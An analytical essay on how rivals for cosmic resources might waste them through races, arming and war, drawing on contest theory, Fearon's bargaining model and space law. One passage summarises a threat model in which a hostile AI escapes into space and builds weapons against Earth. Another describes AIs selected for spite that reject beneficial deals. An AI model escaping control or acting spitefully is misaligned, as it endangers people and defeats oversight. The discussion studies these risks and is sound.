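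A group does not have to gather resources from very far away before extra resources stop being useful. The volume it must harvest grows in proportion to γ, so the radius grows only with the cube root of γ. One solar system can already supply enough energy to reach a γ of 2, and reaching a γ of 10⁸ takes a radius just 464 times larger. Sandberg concludes that powering the expansion uses a very small share of the space it reaches. His formulas support this conclusion for speed, but they support it for the number of probes only if dust does not make vast redundancy necessary and rivals do not keep launching more probes to improve their odds.

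### Using resources too soon

Sandberg's warning that early use of resources could lose a factor of 10³⁰ rests on an argument he made with Armstrong and Ćirković in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017). They start from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Any long computation has to erase bits to correct its errors. The radiation that fills space will cool from about 3 degrees above absolute zero now to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees in 1.4 trillion years. Energy saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

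On this view, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should claim its resources and then go dormant. The three call this aestivation, the summer counterpart of hibernation, and propose that it could explain why nobody has seen any aliens. Their argument assumes that the civilisation has solved its internal coordination problems and can hold what it has claimed.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument leaves out other places to put the waste. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else, and under Landauer's principle this takes a lot of energy only if the disorder has to go into warm radiation. Today's universe is full of matter that is not in equilibrium, such as hot and cold bodies side by side. An engine running between two such bodies can power the erasure and push the disorder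 into the colder one. Each unit of order used this way erases one bit, whatever the temperature of the sky.

Waiting for a colder sky therefore helps a civilisation only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised his argument fairly. Their reply removes the reason to expect a gain of 10³⁰ from waiting in the present era, though they caution that both arguments rest on a simplified picture of the expanding universe.

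Racing is still harmful under this reply, because burning fuel permanently uses up order. Bennett and colleagues also find another reason to expand. A civilisation gains by controlling even inert matter, which it can use as insulation to trap radiation that will later be warmer than the sky.

The dispute has little effect on D for the race itself. If a tonne of matter will be worth 10³⁰ times more in the far future, the matter burnt as fuel and the matter won as a prize both gain value by that factor, so the fraction lost stays the same. The factor would matter if rivals consumed whole galaxies early because they did not expect to keep them. Early use would then destroy almost all the value under Sandberg's argument, but far less under the reply by Bennett and colleagues.

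## The cost of holding what has been claimed

Whoever wins a star system may then have to defend it. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably take a system someone else has settled. If he is wrong, rivals could keep putting resources into the contest for as long as the stars shine. Economists study this problem with guns-and-butter models, in which each side divides its resources between arms and production.

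### Arming and producing

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo built such a model in 1954, but few economists took up the idea until around 1990, when Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas and others developed it.

Suppose n equal rivals each hold resources R. Rival i puts Fᵢ into arms and produces with the rest. Arms then decide who gets the combined output, by the same rule as in a Tullock contest, so rival i's income is

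[Fᵢʳ / (F₁ʳ + … + Fₙʳ)] · (nR − F₁ − … − Fₙ)

One more unit of arms raises a rival's share of the output. It also lowers the output by one unit, but the rival would have received only a fraction of that unit. When everyone spends the same amount F, the extra share is r(n − 1)/(n²F), total output is n(R − F), and each rival receives 1/n of it. The gain from one more unit of arms equals the loss when

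r(n − 1)(R − F) / (nF) = 1/n

which gives an arming share of

F / R = r(n − 1) / (1 + r(n − 1))

| Decisiveness (r) | 2 rivals | 3 rivals | 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 17% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| 3 | 75% | 86% | 96% |

If the prize is everything the rivals could produce without arms, D equals the arming share. The formula holds at any r because a rival never gains by disarming, which would leave it with nothing.

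These shares are far above the 2.5 per cent of world output that governments spend on their armed forces. One reason is that the model assumes all output can be seized. If a rival can seize only a fraction φ of what others produce, the same steps give an arming share of φ/2 for two rivals with r = 1. When φ is a tenth, each rival devotes 5 per cent of its resources to arms instead of 50.

### When a standoff lasts

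*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) defines anarchy as a system in which rivals can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Its examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, claim jumpers in the California gold rush and elephant seals fighting over females. Hirshleifer argues that such a system can be orderly, but only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise it gives way to a formless state he calls "amorphy", or to something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

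Whether a standoff survives small disturbances depends on r, the decisiveness of fighting. Suppose two sides each put the same fraction of their territory's output into arms, and each round of fighting divides the territory again. If one side starts with T times as much territory as the other, it has T times the arms, so it holds Tʳ times as much after the next round. When r is below 1, the lead shrinks and the standoff corrects itself. At an r of 0.5, for example, a lead of 4 to 1 falls to 2 to 1 and then to 1.4 to 1. When r is above 1, the lead grows, so a small accident can end the standoff. At an r of 2, a lead of 1.1 to 1 grows to 21 to 1 after five rounds.

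Rivals need a minimum income to survive, which limits how many can coexist. With r = 1 and resources of 100 each, two rivals keep an income of 50 each after arming, but ten rivals keep only 10 each. If a settlement needs 20 to maintain itself, ten such rivals cannot last.

In space, then, a low r would reduce the arming share and keep the borders stable. With a high r, the rivals would spend heavily at first, but one of them would probably absorb the others, and the spending could then stop. Someone who cares only about waste might prefer that outcome to an endless standoff, though the losers would not.

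### Why the weaker side may fight harder

Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith make the same argument in a handbook chapter on experimental economics, also titled *The Paradox of Power*, and add that the richer side pulls further ahead only when conflict is decisive enough.

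Suppose one side has 140 units of resources and the other has 60, with r = 1. Each side again weighs a larger share of the output against less output to share, and each puts 50 units into arms. That is 83 per cent of the poorer side's resources and 36 per cent of the richer side's. They then split an output of 100 equally, so the side that started with 30 per cent of the resources ends with half of the income.

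Total spending on arms is the same as it would be if each side had 100. Waste falls when rivals differ in how much they value the prize or how well they fight, but a moderate difference in wealth alone does not reduce it here.

If the gap in resources is too wide, the poorer side cannot match the richer side's spending on arms. When the richer side has 180 and the poorer side has 20, the poorer side puts all 20 into arms, and the richer side does best to spend about 43. When r is 1, the poorer side receives 32 per cent of the output, more than three times its share of the resources. It receives about 10 per cent when r is 3, which equals its share of the resources, and only 7 per cent when r is 4.

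*The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022) describes a version of the model in which each side's production can make the other's more valuable, as trade does. When the sides are equal, this does not change the share of resources each devotes to arming, because trade raises both what a side loses by arming and what it can win. In any case, rivals light-years apart could trade little except information.

The paradox means that a much poorer neighbour could remain a costly threat to a power that wins most of the nearby stars. The model assumes, however, that the poorer side can fight for the combined output of both. If the richer side can secure most of what it holds, its neighbour has much less reason to arm.

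### Prizes that have to be won again

If a holder expects to lose its prize eventually, both it and its rivals will value the prize less. Aidt and Hillman (2008) ask in *Enduring Rents* whether this reduces total waste. In their model, a prize yields a fixed amount each period, and the winner keeps it into the next period with probability p. Otherwise, everyone can compete for it again.

Suppose the prize pays 10 a year and each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before. The whole stream is worth 100 today. If the holder is sure to keep the prize, rivals hold one contest for 100 and, under full dissipation, spend 100. If p is 0.5, winning is worth only

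10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 18.2

so the first contest uses up 18.2. But in each later year there is a 50 per cent chance of another contest that uses up the same amount. Counted at today's value, those later contests cost 81.8, and the total is 100 again.

Insecure possession therefore spreads the waste over time without reducing it. Aidt and Hillman prove this for any p, provided that the contestants in each contest together spend as much as the prize is worth. When they let the prize disappear temporarily, its value and the spending on it fall by the same proportion. If each contest is instead a Tullock contest in which spending equals half the prize's value, the same arithmetic gives a total loss of half that value.

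If something later makes possession secure, its timing affects how much is saved. When p is 0.5, a lasting defence advantage that appeared just after the first contest would save the remaining 81.8. It would save less if rivals expected it, because they would fight harder to win the first contest.

Aidt and Hillman assume that the current holder has no advantage when the contest reopens. That assumption fits a licence that a ministry reassigns, but the holder of a star system already has industry there and can see attackers coming. The cost of keeping the system therefore depends on how hard it is to attack.

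### Attacking across light-years

An attacker could use beams, fast projectiles or ships that stop and build. Distance affects each of them differently.

A beam of light arrives without warning, but the attacker has to aim it using old information. A target 10 light-years away appears as it was 10 years ago, and the beam takes another 10 years to arrive. If the target is a habitat that can drift in any direction at up to 10 kilometres a second, the attacker must sweep every place it could have reached in those 20 years. Destroying the habitat might take 10¹⁰ joules per square metre, enough to boil away about a tonne of rock over each square metre. The table gives rough times for such a sweep by an attacker that puts all the light of its star, or of its galaxy, into the beam.

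| Distance to target | Age of information on arrival | Power of beam | Time to sweep all possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun to Earth | 17 minutes | One star | 0.01 seconds |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | One star | 100 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | One galaxy | 20 million years |

The last row covers the whole disc of a galaxy like ours, attacked from Andromeda. Each habitat would be hit about once in 20 million years. A defender that can rebuild within decades would hardly notice, and doubling the attacker's fire would change almost nothing, so r is close to zero. Within a solar system, the side that fires first hits whatever it aims at, and a small lead could decide the war. Wars between neighbouring stars fall between these two cases.

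Stars and planets cannot dodge a beam, however far away it is fired from. A beam with the Sun's full output would deliver enough energy in a week to pull the Earth apart. A cautious civilisation would therefore have to live in scattered, moving habitats and treat anything it built around a star as expendable. It would gather less energy than it could with large fixed collectors, and its computers would take longer to exchange data because they would be farther apart. If scattering reduces output by a tenth, a tenth of the prize is lost even if nobody builds a weapon.

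Fast projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but they arrive after the light from their launch. For a projectile at speed v from a distance of L light-years, a defender that sees the launch has a warning, in years, of

L · (c/v − 1)

If a projectile travels at 0.99c, the defender can see the launch 5 seconds before it arrives if it crosses from the Sun to the Earth, 37 days before if it comes from 10 light-years away, and 25,000 years before if it comes from Andromeda. The defender can deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. Pushing a one-tonne projectile sideways at 1 kilometre a second takes about 1/250,000 of the energy that launched it, even using only the pressure of light, and puts it 86,000 kilometres off course after a day. The projectile can steer back while its sensors and engine still work, so the defender would also try to burn those out. An attacker might hide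 the launch or send enough projectiles to overwhelm the defences.

To take a system and use it, the attacker has to send ships that stop. With a perfect rocket, delivering one kilogram at speed v uses 1/(1 − v/c) kilograms of matter, including the fuel for stopping and the energy for launching. The defender doesn't have to make this delivery because its equipment is already there.

Suppose this is the only difference between the two sides, r is 1, and the defender arms first, in view of the attacker. If an attacker uses θ kilograms of matter for each kilogram it delivers, a defender that spends d can match an attack that uses θd. The first unit of matter spent on an attack then brings an expected gain of V/(θd), so once the defender has spent V/θ, no attack is expected to gain more than it uses.

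| Attack speed | Matter used per kilogram delivered (θ) | Warning over 10 light-years | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99c | 100 | 37 days | 0.01 |
| 0.9c | 10 | 1.1 years | 0.10 |
| 0.5c | 2 | 10 years | 0.50 |
| 0.1c | 1.1 | 90 years | 0.52 |

In the first three rows the defender deters the attack completely. At 0.1c deterrence would take too many resources, so both sides spend some on the contest. The resources needed for transport protect a defender well against a fast attack but hardly at all against a slow one. Warning protects the defender against a slow fleet, because it has decades to build and can fire on the fleet with fresher information each year. The ships also have to brake, which is hard to hide because a braking rocket points its exhaust at its destination.

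### Destroying what cannot be held

Sandberg treats claims as safe because, he reasons, a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could use up its resources instead of letting an invader have them. The invader would end up with less than it had spent, so it would have no reason to come. This argument does not depend on winning battles, but Sandberg makes an exception for invaders that want something other than resources.

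The less an attack costs, the more of the system the defender must be ready to destroy to deter it. Suppose a system is worth 100, and an attack costs 20 and succeeds half the time. The attacker expects to gain 30. If the defender would destroy 80 per cent of the system before losing it, the attacker expects to lose 10 and stays away. But if the attack costs only 1, the defender would have to destroy more than 98 per cent. Launching a few probes costs a tiny fraction of what a star is worth, so the threat to destroy works only alongside defences that make a small attack hopeless.

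Destroying a star is also slow unless the defender can convert the star's matter directly into energy, as Sandberg assumes. Using only the star's own light for power, lifting away all its gas would take tens of millions of years. A defender with 37 days of warning could wreck its own industry, but the invader would still get the star.

The threat also has to be believable. Once the battle is lost, the defender gains nothing by burning what is left, and it would do better to accept an offer to keep a tenth. It has even less reason to destroy the system if it sees some value in what the invader would do with it. The defender might commit itself in advance with machinery that carries out the threat automatically. AIs may be better than governments at making such commitments, but an error in the machinery could destroy a system nobody had attacked.

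### What could favour the attacker

Wei Dai has pointed out that aggressors can also threaten destruction. In the 2026 discussion that produced the two-galaxy model, he argued that large wars could destroy or degrade much of what everyone is competing for. Even if no war happens, the threat of one gives the more ruthless side the same bargaining advantage that a willingness to risk disaster would. Beams suit such threats because they can wreck a fixed system without capturing it.

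His other point concerns black holes. A larger black hole is colder, and the amount of disorder it can absorb grows with the square of its mass. If a civilisation's computing is limited by where it can put its waste heat, doubling its matter could quadruple the computing it can do. Suppose two neighbours hold one unit of matter each, worth 1 to its owner. Both units together would be worth 4 to a conqueror, so the attacker stands to gain 3, while the defender stands to lose only 1. By the formula for unequal stakes in a Tullock contest with r = 1, they spend 0.75 between them, compared with 0.5 if both stakes were 1, and the attacker wins three times in four.

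Because of the same property, neighbours would gain from pooling their matter voluntarily. Participants in an older forum discussion of Dai's idea saw this as a reason to expect less of a free-for-all. The gain depends on bringing the matter together, which would be slow across a galaxy.

A defence advantage between stars gives little protection to a civilisation that has not yet left home. The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* considers an AI that escapes into space while friendly AI systems stay on Earth. The companies, police forces or governments that control the friendly systems might not support settling space, or might lack a mandate for it. The hostile AI could then gather resources unopposed and build weapons such as a large laser, and the Earth would be an easy target at that range.

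Assadi considers it unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence. He compares a strong defence advantage to the position of hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans, who kept their way of life because farming peoples could not reach them until ships improved. The speed of light should be a more lasting barrier, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Assadi adds that until then, people might have to give up present consumption to benefit from a defence advantage far in the future.

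### Two cases

In the guns-and-butter formula, the share of resources that goes into arms depends heavily on distance. Suppose two equal powers share a solar system, where striking first is a great advantage, and r is 3. Each puts 75 per cent of its resources into arms. If they could scatter and protect themselves well enough to bring r down to 1, the share would fall to 50 per cent.

If the two powers are in separate galaxies, even doubling their effort barely changes who holds what, so r is low. The arming share is 9 per cent if r is 0.1 and 1 per cent if r is 0.01. Once the expansion of the universe has permanently separated the galaxies, r is zero and neither side has any reason to arm. These values of r are guesses, since nobody has measured r for a war in space.

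When r is low, extra effort by either side has little effect on the outcome. A defence advantage instead makes each unit of the defender's effort more effective, so a small defence can deter an attack even when r is 1. Distance probably helps the defender both by lowering r and by creating a defence advantage.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk about competing with Locusts thought it about 80 per cent likely that defence has the advantage in space in most respects, because whoever reaches a system first can protect it with a small fraction of its resources. The commenter therefore estimated that unrestrained competition with Locusts would lose perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation.

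That figure treats the loss as total if attackers have the advantage and as zero if defenders do. Combining the two cases above gives a similar expected loss of 22 per cent, from a 20 per cent chance of losing 75 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of losing 9 per cent. A third of that expected loss comes from the futures in which defence works. If r between galaxies is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the expected loss is 16 per cent. But the commenter also counted stars that pass to rivals with bad values, and D leaves those out unless the rivals burn them.

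The commenter accepted that defence could take a lot of resources if the most efficient structures in space are too large to dodge attacks. There might also be ways to destroy resources on a vast scale, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter guessed a 40 per cent chance that something like this is possible. If it is, someone with very few resources could destroy everything within reach, however well the owners had defended their systems.

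## Agreements that would avoid the waste, and what stands in their way

Rivals who could foresee how a contest would turn out could divide the prize in advance and keep what they would have spent on competing. In the licence example, each firm spends 25 and expects a profit of 25, so both would prefer any division of the 100 that gives each more than 25. One firm could take the licence and pay the other anything between 25 and 75.

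The gap between those limits is 50, which is the amount the contest would waste, so a more wasteful contest leaves more room for a bargain.

Unequal rivals can also gain from bargaining. In the Tullock contest where one rival values the prize at 1 and the other at 0.5, their expected profits are 0.444 and 0.056. If they can divide the prize, both do better under any deal that gives the first rival between 44 and 89 per cent of it.

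Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, applies this reasoning to states. Two states dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of getting it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split between $31 and $69. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides shares c₁ and c₂ of the prize, both prefer to give A any share between

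p − c₁ and p + c₂

Since fighting always wastes something, there is always a range of deals that both sides would prefer to it, and Fearon asks why rational leaders would fail to reach one. He considers three explanations: the two sides have private information, they cannot commit to a deal, or they cannot divide the prize.

An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) traces this approach to the economist Ronald Coase. Coase's conditions for efficient bargaining were perfect information, no transaction costs and a legal framework of liability. Rivals for cosmic resources would start without the legal framework and probably without perfect information.

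### Private information

If each of Fearon's states felt sure of winning, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate of each side's chances, so at least one side must know something the other does not.

Suppose state B makes state A a single offer. B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A is weak and would win half the time, and a 20 per cent chance that A is strong and would win 80 per cent of the time. A would settle for $30 if weak and $60 if strong. If B offers $60, A always accepts and B keeps $40. If B offers $30, it has an 80 per cent chance of keeping $70 and a 20 per cent chance of a war that is worth nothing to it on average. The low offer is worth $56 on average, more than the $40 B would keep with the high offer, so B makes the low offer and accepts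 a 20 per cent risk of war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off.

A strong A can't prevent the war by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement to get the extra $30. Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it claimed to have even odds, and proving the claim would have revealed the plan that made the odds even. States in this position often prove their resolve by doing something dangerous, such as mobilising troops, which can start the war they hoped to avoid.

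AI systems might have safer ways to prove what they know. The series of posts *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines whether highly capable AIs would still fight wars that all of them would rather avoid. Each AI could, for example, copy itself and let the copies inspect one another. The copies would then send back only the facts needed to reach a bargain.

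Sometimes every rival's strength becomes known simply because rivals can prove it. The strongest discloses first, because it has the most to gain. Anyone who stays silent then looks weaker than average, so the next strongest discloses too, and so on until only the weakest has any reason to stay silent.

This process can stop early if the proof itself is dangerous to share. For example, a rival that displays its fleet to prove its strength also shows where to attack. *Conditional Recall* (2025) illustrates the general problem with the economist Kenneth Arrow's example of a buyer who wants to inspect information before paying for it, but has no need to pay after inspecting it. The paper says that AI agents can narrow gaps in information, but that the parties still cannot promise not to exploit what they learn.

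Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes conditional disclosure as a remedy. One side reveals its strength and its secret weapon only after the other makes a binding commitment not to use that knowledge against it. They then settle the dispute by a lottery in which each side's odds equal its chance of winning a war. This works only if both sides can make binding commitments.

Without that ability, a well-informed AI can harm the side it serves. In one game in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), an AI learns what type of defender it is protecting and can reveal this publicly before an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor one and none. The defender would do better on average if the AI could commit in advance to silence. But once the AI knows the defender's type, it has a reason to reveal it, so the attacker does not believe a promise of silence.

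Inspection also has practical limits. The inspected copy must match the system that is actually running, and even then a rival could withhold information from that system about launchers hidden elsewhere. Sandberg's poorer group, which does better by hiding its choice of targets, would have a strong reason to try this. Clifton adds that a vast civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that learning it would require resource-intensive simulations. AI therefore seems likely to reduce the information problem most between rivals close enough to check each other's factories as well as their software.

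### The inability to commit

Even rivals who know everything about each other may not trust a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who is betrayed may not survive to retaliate.

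The same problem arises between states when attacking first brings a large advantage. Suppose whoever attacks first has a 75 per cent chance of winning the $100 prize, and fighting still costs each side $20. Attacking first is then worth $55 on average, and no division of $100 can give both sides that much. In general, no peaceful split holds if the gain in the chance of winning from attacking first, rather than being attacked, exceeds the two sides' combined costs as a share of the prize. Here the gain is 50 percentage points and the costs are 40 per cent of the prize.

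A second commitment problem arises when power is shifting. In an example based on Powell's model, two equal powers share an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20 of it. If they fight now, each expects 40 a year. Suppose one of them will soon be strong enough to win 80 per cent of the time. It will then expect 64 a year from a war and demand at least that much, leaving the other no more than 36. The declining power does better to attack now, as long as it cares enough about the future. If the rising power's chance of winning would reach only 70 per cent, it could demand 56, and the declining power would accept the remaining 44.

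The rising power would promise its rival 45 a year forever to avoid an early attack, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. Powell finds that a large, rapid shift in power is the shared cause of several kinds of war, including surprise attacks.

AI could produce such shifts if it let one side's industry double every month. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes commitment problems as a greater danger than private information in the period before advanced AI arrives.

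*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The state knows whether it would respect its rival's sovereignty afterwards, but the rival does not. The rival sees the state's signal, then decides whether to attack before the state gains that advantage. A state that planned to dominate would also want to look harmless, so words alone should do little to reassure the rival. Giving up part of the lead would be more convincing, because an aggressor would lose more by doing so than a peaceful state would.

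### What AI could add to a promise

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unconditional commitments from conditional ones. If one firm in the licence example commits unconditionally to spend 1, the other can cheaply outspend it. Suppose the first firm instead commits to spend 1 if the other is bound to do the same, and 25 otherwise. The second firm then expects a net gain of 49 if it accepts and at most 25 if it refuses. It therefore accepts, and both firms spend only 1. This requires no outside enforcer, provided that the commitment is real and the second firm can verify it.

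Clifton suggests that AIs could go further and jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, called a value handshake. Unlike a court or a police force, such a successor could travel on every ship. Neither side would need to trust the other's future intentions, as long as both could inspect the successor and neither kept a private force that could overrule it.

Timing may be the greatest difficulty. Clifton points out that AIs might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can design trustworthy successors or examine an opponent's inner workings. Building a more transparent system could also take time and put its builder behind in a race. The problem is worst early on, when several AI systems are growing quickly and rivals are still close enough for a first strike to be worthwhile.

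Firm commitments can also conflict. Suppose two AIs each bind themselves to demand 60 out of 100, because each thinks the other will probably ask for less. The demands can't both be met, and neither side can back down. Clifton suggests fallback commitments, under which parties with incompatible demands move to a second bargaining procedure, and to a third if that also fails. The fallback has to be in place before the demands conflict, and both sides have to recognise it.

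He also warns that a small improvement in commitment could make matters worse, because rivals might be able to commit to threats before they can commit to peace. Some AIs might also want to fight. If developers select systems for doing better than their opponents, rather than for doing well, they may reward the same spite that spreads in small evolving populations. Such a system might count its opponent's losses as gains and turn down deals that a self-interested one would accept.

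### Prizes that seem impossible to divide

Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing of his three explanations, because most disputes involve several issues and one side can pay the other for giving way. He mentions Mafia bosses who avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Nineteenth-century governments bought and sold territory, though nationalism later made this harder.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose a war would give each side a half chance of winning an indivisible territory but destroy a fifth of its value. The war is then worth 40 per cent of the territory's original value to each side, while a fair coin toss is worth 50 per cent. Both sides prefer the coin toss, but the loser has to give up the territory when it could still fight for it.

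The stars would be easy to divide. Rivals could split 10²² of them in almost any proportion, and could share the Sun's light according to the area of each side's collectors. The black holes in Wei Dai's argument are worth more when neighbours pool their matter, but even these need not have a single owner, because the neighbours could share the computing time. Control of the Earth, or of the first system able to launch probes, would be harder to divide. Rivals could still share control or draw lots for it, which would be easier for AIs able to bind themselves to the result than for states.

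### Why peace can still use up resources

A bargain saves the whole cost of a contest only if the rivals make it before they start spending. If the two firms agree before they lobby, they save 50. If they each spend 25 on preparations before negotiating, an agreement can't recover that money.

Rivals may spend heavily before talking because a stronger position brings better terms. Suppose that two equal rivals arm first and bargain afterwards. War would destroy a share d of the prize, and they agree to divide this saving equally. A rival that would win a war with probability p then receives

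p(1 − d)V + dV/2

Arms can raise p, but they do not affect the second term. With r = 1, arming is therefore a Tullock contest for a prize of (1 − d)V, and

D = (1 − d)/2

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the rivals never fight but use up 40 per cent of it arming themselves. If war would destroy nine-tenths, they use up only 5 per cent, because the chance of winning a ruined prize gives them little bargaining power.

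*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states that arm over many periods to deter attacks and to influence how they settle their disputes. They can agree to limit arms, but a state that disarms too far invites an attack. A state that spends heavily on defense also gets less out of peace, so it has less to lose by attacking, and its rival must arm more in response.

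At some point, war may use up fewer resources than deterrence. For example, suppose two equal powers split an income of 100 a year and must together spend 20 of it on arms for ever. Each enjoys 40 a year. If one war would permanently reduce the income by 10 but leave the winner with no need for arms, each could expect an average of 45 a year from fighting. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war. An agreement would have to reduce the arms as well as divide the income, so each side would again have to trust the other. Arms limits should matter less between distant galaxies, where rivals have little reason to arm, than inside one solar system.

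### The advantage of a credible threat

A peaceful agreement can also favour whoever is most willing to cause a disaster. Suppose one rival can credibly threaten to destroy the whole prize unless it receives 80 per cent. The other is better off accepting 20 per cent than getting nothing. If the second rival cares what happens to the prize, it can't gain by making the same threat, because nobody would believe it.

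This is the bargaining advantage that Dai sees in a willingness to risk disaster. No resources are wasted, but the more cautious or altruistic side ends up with less. Because D is zero, the dissipation rate does not include this loss. It is a loss only to those who prefer what the cautious side would have done with its share, but for them it could be larger than the waste from an ordinary race.

The cautious side could commit in advance to refuse such demands. If the other side learns of this commitment in time, it has nothing to gain from making threats. If it doesn't, it may already have committed to its threat and may carry it out. Clifton describes a way to limit the damage, called a surrogate goal. Designers build an AI to respond to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as if it were a threat to what they value. A threatener could then get the same concessions by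 targeting the surrogate, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. The designers would have to convince the threatener that the AI responds this way.

Successful threats also encourage others to acquire the means to make them. If a rival gains a larger share by appearing ruthless, others may build weapons or alter their AI systems to appear ruthless too, and that competition uses up part of what the agreement saves.

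### Property rights and the race to arrive first

People on Earth avoid many contests because the law already establishes who owns what. But some property rules cause contests. Under a rule of first possession, an unclaimed resource belongs to whoever takes it first, which gives people a reason to arrive too early.

Suppose a plot of land costs 1,000 to settle, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and the plot's yearly return is low but grows by 3 per cent a year. A secure owner would wait until the plot returned 50 a year, because before then the interest on the 1,000 is worth more than the harvest. At that point the plot is worth

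50 / (0.05 − 0.03) = 2,500

and the owner makes a profit of 1,500. If the land is free to the first arrival, someone will come a little sooner to secure that profit, and someone else sooner still. This stops when the plot returns only 20 a year and is worth exactly the 1,000 it costs to settle. Settlers arrive about 31 years too early and make no profit, so the race has used up the entire value of the land without a fight.

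Yoram Barzel found this effect in research races in *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968). Terry Anderson and Peter Hill applied similar reasoning to the American West in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990). Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers could get 160 acres by living on the land and farming it for five years, so they had to arrive before farming was profitable. The waste is smaller if one settler has much lower costs than everyone else, because that settler only needs to arrive just before the next one would.

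In an online exchange with Hanson, Dai said he had learned from a professor that the homestead laws caused a wasteful land rush, and he asked whether the same would be true of unclaimed space. Hanson agreed that homesteading encourages people to arrive too early. But he added that early settlers also build things that make life easier for those who follow, which encourages people to arrive too late. He said economists agree that both effects exist but find them hard to weigh, so it can be hard to know whether settlers came too early or too late.

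Dai then asked whether the answer was equally unclear for the frontier in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Hanson thought it was clearer there because that scenario has little innovation or infrastructure. That leaves almost nothing to offset the race effect, so settlement does look too fast.

This supports Hanson on the direction of the effect but doesn't show that the loss is large. Homesteaders had to farm their plots to keep them, so coming early meant years of poor harvests. A probe, by contrast, could secure a star system and leave most of it untouched until the resources were more useful. Arriving early would then waste mainly the resources spent on the voyage, which are tiny compared with what a star is worth. The loss would be much greater if settlers had to use up a system at once to keep competing, as they might at a frontier with thousands of hops.

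### Enforcing a claim from far away

In the same exchange, Hanson said that property rights would be very hard to have on such a frontier, because anyone sent to enforce them would arrive too late to matter. Sandberg concludes from the same distances that the parties need good ground rules before they separate. The two views are compatible. If nobody can enforce a rule later, only rules that hold without enforcement from home will work.

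Automated settlement might make such rules possible. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, considers small, fast, self-copying probes. One short burst of launches might settle most of the places anyone will ever reach, and could be hard to reverse. Rivals who wanted to divide the stars could inspect each other's probes before launch to check that they would leave the other side's stars alone. Enforcement would then take place while inspectors could still reach every probe.

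Anyone who launched secretly or stayed outside the agreement could still undermine it. If claims are easy to defend once settled, a late cheater would find most systems occupied, so the main danger is someone who launches before the others. The parties would have to watch the whole solar system for unauthorised launches and be able to stop them. Hanson allows that a government that started early enough might manage this, but it could also become the tyranny Carlsmith fears.

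### What space law now allows

Current law does little to settle these questions. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) explains that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 declares space open to all and bans nations from appropriating celestial bodies, but has no enforcement mechanism. Governments that wanted to divide the stars would first have to change or replace that ban.

The U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 gives American citizens the right to sell resources they extract. The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles with 67 signatories by mid-2026, affirm that extraction does not count as national appropriation. Under these rules, a company can own the metal it takes from an asteroid without owning the asteroid. This is again a rule of first possession, so it rewards whoever extracts fastest.

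Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed their own laws on space resources, and China has a rival framework for lunar research. The largest space powers have not joined the Moon Agreement of 1979, a more demanding treaty on shared resources.

### Would early division only move the contest?

Parties would have reason to compete over the terms of any agreement to divide the stars in advance. Marcuzzi and Terzi expect the first companies and agencies to operate in space to have the most influence over its rules, partly because they will know more about conditions there than any government on Earth. By their count, SpaceX launched close to 80 per cent of all mass sent to orbit in 2025, so competition to set those rules may already have begun.

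Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that groups will divide space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. Groups that expect this have a reason to build up power beforehand, since any gain would increase their share, just as spending does in a Tullock contest with r = 1. Krueger's importers built needless factories to win licences under the same kind of rule.

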